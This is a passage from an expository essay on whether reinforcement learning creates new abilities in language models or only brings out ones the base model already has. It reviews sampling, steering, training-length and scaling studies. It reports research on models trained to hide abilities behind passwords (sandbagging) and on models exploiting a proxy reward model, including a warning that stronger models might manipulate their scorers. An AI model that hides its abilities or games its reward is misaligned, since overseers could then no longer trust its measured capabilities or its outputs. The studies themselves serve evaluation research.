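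Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time, and the results can differ. Suppose a model starts 40% of its answers with approach A, which it always finishes the same way, and 60% with approach B, which it finishes in one of two equally likely ways. The most probable complete answer is A, at 0.4, while the two versions of B have 0.3 each. At the temperature that corresponds to α = 4, the choice between A and B depends only on the 40% and 60% probabilities, and the model picks B about 84% of the time. Power sampling uses the probabilities of the complete answers and picks A about 61% of the time. This may help with reasoning, because an opening that looks promising can lead only to continuations that the model considers unlikely.

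Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, the model rewrites everything after it, and the software keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns to each version. This is repeated ten times before the model writes the next block. The procedure never checks whether an answer is correct.

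They compared this with GRPO training on competition problems. These scores are percentages for a single final answer. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and Phi-3.5-mini is an instruction-tuned model from Microsoft.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
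| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model on MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's improvement, and lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%. Most of this training run's improvement on single answers was therefore elicitation. Power sampling also kept the answers varied. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every *k* greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large *k*.

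The Phi results are weak evidence about what a good training run could do. Power sampling beat GRPO by almost 60 points on HumanEval, but GRPO had made that model worse at programming and had hardly improved its maths.

Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du point out that this takes about as much compute as generating eight rollouts per problem in one pass of GRPO. But power sampling needs that compute for every answer, whereas training needs it only once. The method also depends on the base model assigning high probability to good answers, so it can't be expected to find a solution that depends on an idea the model is very unlikely to produce. Its success on MATH500 is not evidence about problems of that kind.

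### Random rewards, wrong rewards and a single problem

Another test keeps the training but removes the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward and measured the improvement on MATH-500. The table gives the gains reported in the first version of the paper.

| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
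|---|---:|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards or on a single problem produced most of the gain from real rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics and a single problem contains little, so it is hard to argue that this model was learning new mathematics from the real rewards. The single-problem result is weaker evidence about the length of training, because a run can repeat one problem for any number of steps.

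Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can help because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In their account, clipping favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out a program that it never runs, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% under these uninformative rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no equally useful habit to strengthen and often gained nothing.

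Researchers disagree about this explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two others. The first is that the pretraining data contained the test problems, which is called contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. On a set of uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the benefit of random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation, suggesting that the training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The second explanation is that stronger models gain more under random rewards, regardless of model family, because the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

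Some apparent gains may also come from underestimating the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and one on training with a single example. In most of them, the score given for the starting model was well below the score in official releases or standardised tests. Sometimes the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. They list causes such as unsuitable temperatures, too short a limit on answers, no worked examples in the prompt, and software that fails to find the answer in the text.

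Karan and Du's table is consistent with that objection. For the same model on the same benchmark, lowering the temperature added 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Lowering the temperature also changes entropy, but without training. The similar gains don't prove that the two methods work in the same way, but researchers who omit the temperature test can't claim that their training did more than lowering the temperature would.

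Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to avoid contamination, and tested copies of OLMo 2 that its developers had saved during pretraining. Two copies both solved 3.5% of the problems before GRPO with correct rewards, but after it, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

In their most informative experiment, they kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, but replaced each question with random tokens and assigned the rewards at random. One of 32 runs raised the model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no measurement went above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics for the model to learn, so it must already have had the ability.

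Random rewards can show that an ability exists, but they are a poor way to make it reliable. In another experiment, 16 runs with random rewards started from a copy that scored 13.5%. The best run ended at 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run also requires checking answers, and choosing one run out of 16 can supply up to 4 bits of information about correctness.

### Steering and what changes inside the model

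Researchers can steer a base model instead of training it, by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. A typical method records the activity when a reasoning model does something useful, such as going back to check a step, and adds a similar pattern to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that base models already have the basic reasoning skills and that reasoning models learn when to use them, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Other studies in the survey found that base models already contain directions for backtracking, or got reasoning behaviour from a base model by training a very small set of extra weights.

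Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the changes that training makes. This tool breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The researchers trained one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and every saved copy, so that a given feature meant the same thing throughout. Their main model was an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, which they trained with GRPO for 600 steps.

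Only about ten features changed substantially. The features that grew stronger responded to paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the markers around formulas. Those that weakened responded more to the content of the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

Two ways of marking the answers explain what these features did. Strict marking required a correct answer inside the tags that earned the reward, while lenient marking accepted a correct answer in any form:

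| Model | Strict | Lenient | Used the tags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the effect of training, but most of that effect was learning where to put the answer. Under lenient marking, the scores differ by less than the margin of error. Du and colleagues had earlier marked leniently and steered too strongly, which led them to conclude that steering was useless. Their corrected analysis shows that an elicitation test can easily miss an effect because of its settings.

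Putting worked examples in the prompt improved a base model about as much as reinforcement learning did on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but much less on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, while the trained model scored 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Someone who tested only on GSM8K would have concluded that a good prompt can replace reinforcement learning.

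Du and colleagues then tested a Qwen maths base model of the same size. They picked 29 school problems that it got wrong when always choosing the most probable token, and that its trained version got right. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This is clear elicitation, but the problems were not very hard for the base model, which solved them in 23.5% of single attempts. The sample is also too small to rule out exceptions. If 10% of all the problems fixed by training were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

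The instruction-tuned model's scores seemed to plateau because the training schedule shrank the learning rate towards zero. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. They call this a modest genuine gain in reasoning. However, this score measures single attempts, and the test with 64 attempts was run only on the other model. We therefore can't tell whether the extra steps taught the model to solve anything it couldn't already solve occasionally.

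One result suggests that training does more than switch on something simple. Du and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the base model. Failing to steer a model to an answer is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

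### Models with a known hidden ability

In all these experiments, nobody knows for certain what the base model can do, or therefore how much the tests miss. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues addressed this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding an ability. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when given the password.

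Training on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden ability. Training on one task could also unlock others, including tasks with a different password. Reinforcement learning using only scores still often worked, but less dependably. This matters for superhuman ability because people cannot demonstrate anything beyond the best human performance, so developers would have to rely on scores.

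These locks may be unusually easy to open, since a short period of training put them there. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built locks that were harder to open. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering could not, and only further training worked for writing code. A test that relied on prompts and steering would have missed the programming ability. These studies can't show how often tests miss abilities that pretraining left unused, which may be harder or easier to reach than ones that researchers hid on purpose.

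### What a run of failures shows

Sampling has a limit that no cleverness removes. Setting the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%. If it fails all 1,024 attempts, the rate is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero. Showing that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts with no successes.

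As the waiting-time calculation showed, a success rate just under 0.3% is more than enough for reinforcement learning. To rule out successes this rare, researchers would have to draw at least as many samples from the base model as the training run draws.

Pooling problems gives a tighter limit, but only on the average success rate across them. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at each of 100 problems, that average is probably below 0.003%. One problem could still have a success rate near 0.3% if the rates for the others were practically zero.

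Chance can also make a model appear to gain new abilities. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of 200 problems on each attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it will fail every attempt on about 72 of them. If training changes nothing and researchers sample those 72 again, the model will solve about 46, which would be wrongly counted as new abilities. Researchers can avoid this error by drawing a second set of samples from the base model as well, and crediting training only with successes beyond those in the second set.

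### A protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether long training gives a base model the ability to solve a certain kind of hard maths problem. Before training, it should write down the number of attempts per problem (say, 4,096), the prompts, the sampling settings and the most tuning that will count as elicitation. The tuning limit might be 100 worked solutions, or 1% of the rollouts in the longest run. Qu recommends also fixing in advance the success rates that separate one verdict from another, then varying them afterwards to check whether the verdict changes. He admits there is no principled way to choose them yet.

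The team then samples the base model at several temperatures and with power sampling. It marks answers leniently, so that a model isn't judged unable to solve a problem just because it left out a tag, and reads the reasoning behind a random sample of correct answers to catch lucky guesses. If the model still fails, the team tries giving it worked examples, using a program to check each step, and lightly tuning it on solutions to other problems.

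Step hints can show where the difficulty lies. Qu proposes a "handoff curve", which measures how often the model finishes a correct solution when given its first *t* steps. If the model gets each step of an eight-step solution right half the time, it succeeds in 0.4% of attempts with no hints, 6% with four steps given and 50% with seven. If it instead finds the third step once in a million attempts and gets every other step right 95% of the time, it almost never succeeds with up to two steps given, but succeeds 77% of the time with three. A gradual rise suggests that the model is unreliable, while a sudden rise suggests that it is missing an idea.

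The component skills need testing too. For each step, the team gives the model the result so far, names the operation to perform, and records how often the model carries it out. Qu scores the model by its weakest component, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong. A model with a low score may still have the skill, since some of Qu's models could use an operation inside a longer solution but not by itself. Qu has not yet shown that this score predicts the effect of training better than sampling complete solutions does.

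The team trains the model only after that, for 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 steps, and repeats each length with several random seeds. The problems, batch size, rollouts per problem and algorithm stay the same. The learning rate stays constant throughout training, because a schedule that shrinks it can create a false plateau, as it did for Du and colleagues. One extra run should use the same total number of rollouts as the longest run, but in larger batches and fewer steps, to show whether the number of steps itself matters. Another should use random rewards, to show how much the model improves without any information about correct answers.

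The final test uses fresh problems, either written after the model's pretraining data ends or generated by a program, and kept out of every earlier stage. Each model gets the same number of attempts, including the base model with the best elicitation method found. The results could favour either side of the original exchange, or split between them:

| Result on fresh problems | What it favours |
|---|---|
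| The base model succeeds within the budget, and 500 steps make it reliable | The commenter |
| The base model succeeds within the budget, but only the longest runs make it reliable | The commenter on where the ability came from, the defender on the length of training |
| The base model fails by every method, but the 500-step run succeeds | The defender on the need for new learning, the commenter on the length of training |
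| The base model fails by every method, only the longest runs succeed, and larger batches don't reduce the steps needed | The defender |
| Every model fails | Neither |

If larger batches reduce the steps needed, training was limited by the number of rollouts rather than the number of steps. The defender could still be right that training must use a lot of compute, but the number of steps would depend on how developers divide the rollouts into batches.

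No published study has done all of this on one model. The hardest requirement to meet is probably the number of attempts, because 4,096 attempts at each of 200 problems is already more than 800,000 rollouts, comparable to the number used in many of the training runs described earlier.

### The comparison with human experts

None of these results would show that the model had passed human level, which is a separate baseline. If a model already outperforms the experts in one attempt out of a hundred, elicitation alone could make it superhuman.

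A test for human level has to compare the model with the best people in the field on the same fresh problems. Those people need the same tools as the model and enough time to do their best work, and the graders shouldn't know which answers came from the model. If the model gets 1,024 tries and a program picks out the correct one, the result measures the model and the program together. That may be a fair comparison in programming, where anyone can run the tests, but not in a field where choosing the right answer is most of the work.

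A small test can't settle whether a model is slightly better than experts. If experts solve 90 of 100 problems and the model solves 94, the standard error of the difference is almost four percentage points, so the lead could easily be luck. The test would need roughly 370 problems for a lead of that size to be twice its standard error. Problems that the experts often fail would show a difference more clearly, provided that someone can check the answers. If the model solves those reliably, it has passed the people who took the test. To conclude that it has passed the human level in its training data, the team must also have reason to think that nobody better than those people wrote any of the text it learned from.

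## What frontier models show

The developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, can afford longer reinforcement learning than almost any academic team. If long training produces abilities that short training can't, their models should be among the first to have them. But most of these companies publish little about their training, and a new model usually differs from the last one in several ways.

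### DeepSeek's 10,400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of a large reinforcement learning run. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and trained it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It used GRPO on problems in maths, programming, science and logic, with automatic checks that rewarded correct answers in the required format.

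On the 2024 AIME, the success rate of DeepSeek's model with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% for single attempts, but the current version of DeepSeek's own paper gives 77.9%.

The run lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The software generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one weight update per batch. If each round of generation counted as a step, the run would have lasted 650 steps.

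The reinforcement learning run took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 512 processors. That is about 3.8% of the computing time used for pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, made up of 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The defender's threshold for a large amount was around 10%, but measured in steps rather than computing time.

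Some of the improvement came from letting the model write longer answers. For the first 8,200 steps, answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. DeepSeek then doubled the limit, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. A few updates are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so the higher limit probably explains most of that jump. The later training may still have helped the model use the extra tokens.

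Scores on other tests changed much less than the AIME score. These are percentages:

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 20.1 | 30.3 |

The SimpleQA result looks like elicitation. Practice on maths and logic is unlikely to have taught the model many of the obscure facts in that test, so it probably became better at recalling facts it had already learned. The AIME result is harder to classify. DeepSeek reports that R1, a later model also built from V3-Base, solves 90.0% of the 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts. The same figure for V3-Base would show how many of those problems the base model could already solve.

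### What the base model contributed

DeepSeek's explanation is close to the commenter's. The company says that V3-Base's pretraining text contained a great deal of worked reasoning, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. The web pages DeepSeek collected for pretraining also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add synthetic data on purpose.

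To check whether such text was necessary, the team ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's competition maths without examples from an earlier reasoning model. However, the trained model scored far below R1-Zero after a similar number of steps.

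The base model's size seems to matter too. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models' answers grew longer but repetitive. Since Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, a small model can evidently benefit if its pretraining suits the task. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps with the same batch size as R1-Zero, which was 31 points below R1-Zero's score. But DeepSeek kept the Qwen model's answers to the shorter limit and used a somewhat different mix of problems, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the base model.

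The same 32-billion-weight base model reached 72.6% when it learned to imitate R1's solutions instead. DeepSeek concludes that distillation improves a small model with less compute, which supports the commenter. It also concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require both stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, as the defender argues.

### What other developers have disclosed

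By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was spending a larger share of its budget on this stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That budget includes work other than reinforcement learning, and the figure measures cost rather than steps, so it doesn't quite show that DeepSeek had passed the defender's mark.

OpenAI has published curves but no absolute amounts of compute. When it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed the model's AIME score rising as reinforcement learning compute grew a hundredfold. A chart from the launch of o3 in 2025 extends the curve by another factor of ten. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also gave no figures, but a chart it presented in July 2025 showed the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 using about as much compute as its pretraining.

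In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses these charts to estimate how much compute the training used and what it achieved. The table separates the companies' disclosures from outside estimates.

| Model | What the developer disclosed | Estimate of reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 steps and 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% of pretraining, from two official figures |
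| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training cost above 10% of pretraining | – |
| OpenAI o1 | A curve covering a hundredfold increase | Around 1% of pretraining (Ord) |
| OpenAI o3 | A curve extending to about ten times o1's amount | Around 10% of pretraining, as an illustration (Ord) |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | No training curve | Perhaps ten times o3's amount (Ord) |
| xAI Grok 4 | A chart without figures | About equal to pretraining, as read from the chart (Ord) |

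The GPT-5 estimate is especially indirect. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord had seen a similar gap between o1 and o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so the GPT-5 result is consistent with another tenfold increase. But a better base model could also explain why GPT-5 needed fewer tokens.

### How these models compare with people

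DeepSeek compares R1-Zero's AIME score with the average human contestant's, which is much lower than the best contestant's. R1 later scored 11.3 out of 15 on the 2025 contest, whose problems appeared after R1 was trained, while the average contestant scored 6.2. A student with that score and R1's result in an easier contest would have qualified for the United States olympiad. In programming contests on the website Codeforces, R1-Zero ranked above about 80% of human competitors and R1 above about 96%.

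In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that uses more compute, performed at gold-medal level in the international olympiads for mathematics and informatics. These are contests for secondary-school students, and roughly the top tenth of contestants win gold. Performing at that level does not put the model above the best mathematicians or programmers whose work is in the pretraining data.

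In other ways, even the base model was arguably superhuman. V3-Base scored 87.1% on MMLU before any reinforcement learning, and hardly anyone could do that from memory across 57 subjects that include law, medicine and physics. Specialists might still beat it in their own subjects. Its advantage is breadth, which comes from training on far more text than any person could read.

Speed and persistence can also produce superhuman results. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving an open problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 5,000 attempts. A mathematician who spent a week on each attempt would need almost a century to make that many. The model could outperform the mathematician even if its average attempt were much worse, provided that there was a way to identify the correct proof. AlphaProof, for example, relied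 on Lean to check its proofs.

An unsolved problem is a stronger test of a model if hundreds of experts have spent years on it than if three specialists once considered it. A solution based on an idea that all those experts had missed would be better evidence of superhuman insight, but it still wouldn't show where the insight came from. The model might have combined methods from two distant fields that it learned about in pretraining, and reinforcement learning might only have made it persistent enough to try them together.

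### Does the gain come from longer thinking?

Reasoning models write much longer answers than their predecessors, so their higher scores may reflect more computation per answer rather than better training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the recent improvement came from this extra computation. In one of his examples, Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 3.6 when their answers were the same length. Most of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

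Ord treats Sonnet 3.6 as the base model in this comparison, but it had already gone through post-training. He also thinks it likely, but not certain, that Sonnet 3.7 derives from it. Other changes between the two models could have contributed.

He then compares the returns from longer training with the returns from longer thinking, using OpenAI's charts. Over the range they cover, the score rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

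score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*C*),

where *C* is compute and *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points. The longer curve that includes o3 goes from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, or 15.5 points.

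If a tenfold increase in training gives about half the gain of a tenfold increase in thinking, training needs about twice as many tenfold increases to match it. Ord concludes that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as a hundredfold increase in thinking. The 10,000 is rounded, and the endpoints above give about 4,300-fold for o1's curve and 7,400-fold for the longer one.

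Ord also gives a much rougher estimate, which he calls an educated guess, for a larger improvement. The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggested that a similar gain would need about 1,000 times as much thinking, which by Ord's rule corresponds to a million times as much reinforcement learning. He accepts much of the defender's case because reinforcement learning has a record of taking systems past human level, but he thinks the necessary run may be unaffordable for language models.

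Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because so little of it was being used. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In the essay's first version, from October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more affordable jump in reasoning ability. A month later, he said there might be one or two.

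### Objections to Ord's estimate

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI agrees that thinking longer is often the cheaper option when a model can already solve a task that way. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because it comes from a few points on one company's charts, which had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's later version partly answers this objection by including a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, but the small number of points remains a problem.

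The estimate also depends heavily on the training method. Epoch AI cites a study in which an improved recipe gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase as ordinary GRPO, although at a much smaller scale. If reinforcement learning became twice as effective by this measure, a hundredfold increase would produce the same gain as Ord's 10,000-fold increase.

Epoch AI also points out that longer thinking can't replace training on every task. It says reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking, including many of the long software tasks that the organisation METR uses to measure AI capabilities. These new abilities would count as a capability gain only if the earlier model had the same base and failed under every elicitation method, which is hard to check for commercial models.

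DeepSeek's results show why extra tokens aren't enough by themselves. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers together used more tokens than one R1 answer, yet taking the most common of the 16 barely improved GPT-4o's score. R1 can build on its earlier steps and go back to correct mistakes, which isn't possible across separate short answers.

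Reinforcement learning therefore let R1 use extra computation in a way that GPT-4o couldn't. It could have taught R1 a new skill or strengthened something the base model already did occasionally. The steering experiments described earlier favour the second explanation, because researchers found directions for backtracking inside base models. R1 was trained from V3-Base, not GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show what V3-Base could have done with the same number of tokens and a good prompt.

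### What developers' spending suggests

Another argument is based on how much companies invest in reinforcement learning. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog doubted that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities, partly because OpenAI was investing so much compute in it. The reader also mentioned its success before language models, presumably in systems such as AlphaGo. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who likewise described reinforcement learning as a new focus of scaling.

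The companies have seen private results, so their spending is some evidence that the training works. It is much weaker evidence that the training creates new abilities, because eliciting abilities the base model already has could justify a large budget by itself. A customer will pay far more for a programming assistant that succeeds 95% of the time than for one that succeeds 20% of the time, even if the base model could occasionally do every task.

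A large total number of training steps also doesn't show how many steps a model needs to exceed people at any one task, because the total may be spread across many subjects. Epoch AI says that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to subjects other than maths and programming. If a company trains a model for 2,000 steps in each of 50 fields, it will report 100,000 steps.

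### How much comes from better pretraining

New releases often have better base models as well. Yang and colleagues describe recent reasoning systems as combining large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and more computation when the model is used. An improvement from one release to the next could come from any of these three, or from new data, tools or software.

There is some evidence that pretraining accounts for a good part of frontier models' recent gains. According to Epoch AI, models have been improving quickly at problems they must answer without writing out any reasoning, and reinforcement learning does not seem to drive that trend. A model that can solve more of a problem this way needs fewer written steps, and each step it does write may be more reliable. That would raise its scores after reinforcement learning even if the reinforcement learning itself had not changed.

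Token counts support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with only about 5 million. Longer reasoning can't explain this improvement, but a better base model or better reinforcement learning could.

DeepSeek blames pretraining for V3.2's narrower knowledge of the world. It says the model knows less than leading proprietary models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro because it had less training compute overall. V3.2 is also weaker on complex tasks, but DeepSeek plans to address that by improving both the base model and the post-training, so it evidently doesn't think either one is solely responsible.

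### The missing checkpoints

To separate these explanations, a developer would have to publish test results for copies of one model saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. These would include the base model and copies from, say, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the way through. Each would get the same problems, tools, token limits and number of attempts.

If Ord is right about where the gains come from, the later copies will be only slightly better than the early ones when answers must be short, and their lead will grow when the token limit is raised. As in the protocol described earlier, if only the final copy can solve some problems, whatever the token limit, that would favour the defender. If the 1% copy can already solve nearly all the problems, that would favour the commenter's view that a short run is enough.

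To measure how much pretraining contributed, the developer would also have to give an older base model the same reinforcement learning. If the older model ended up performing much worse, much of the newer model's performance would be due to its pretraining, however long the reinforcement learning run had been.

DeepSeek has released the weights of both V3-Base and R1-Zero, so outsiders can compare the model before and after that run. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not released the base models behind their leading reasoning models. Developers normally save copies of the model during training in case of crashes, so they may already have most of what they need for the test.

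## What more training steps do to the reward signal

The defender worried that a long run has to rely on a reward model, which the model in training learns to exploit. Length alone does not make a run dangerous. OpenAI researchers had already measured this exploitation the year before the exchange.

### A score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested how far a model can train against a reward model before its answers get worse. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion weights, which had already learned to imitate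 human demonstrations, to raise a proxy's score.

The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The gold score followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. A higher α means faster improvement, and a higher β means that the proxy's flaws pull the score down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted best, and they say it probably fails very close to *d* = 0.

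The gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*. It falls back to its starting value at *d* = e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, and assumes that *d* rises by 1 every 100 steps.

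| Training steps | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 448 | 4.48 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 800 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 1,218 | 12.18 | 0.00 |
| 1,500 | 15 | −1.25 |

By step 1,500, this model's answers are worse than before training, even though the reward it trains on may never have stopped rising.

Larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α, so a somewhat better proxy can allow a much longer run before the gold score peaks. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raise the best gold score from 1.79 to 3.09.

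The gold score came from a model, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes people make about what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the formula might not hold for models that can.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Practitioners are familiar with the same pattern. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes runs that seem to be going well because the training reward keeps rising, even though scores on other tests peak and then fall.

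In the 2023 exchange, the commenter expected the problem to disappear with Direct Preference Optimization, a then-new method that trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model to hack. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this kind over-optimise too, and that the 2022 formula fits them well. That work used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score.

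Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons people have made and *K* is the KL divergence that training may use. Once *K* is well above ln *M*, moving further from the starting model can't add to the gain. To make use of one more unit of *K*, developers need about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

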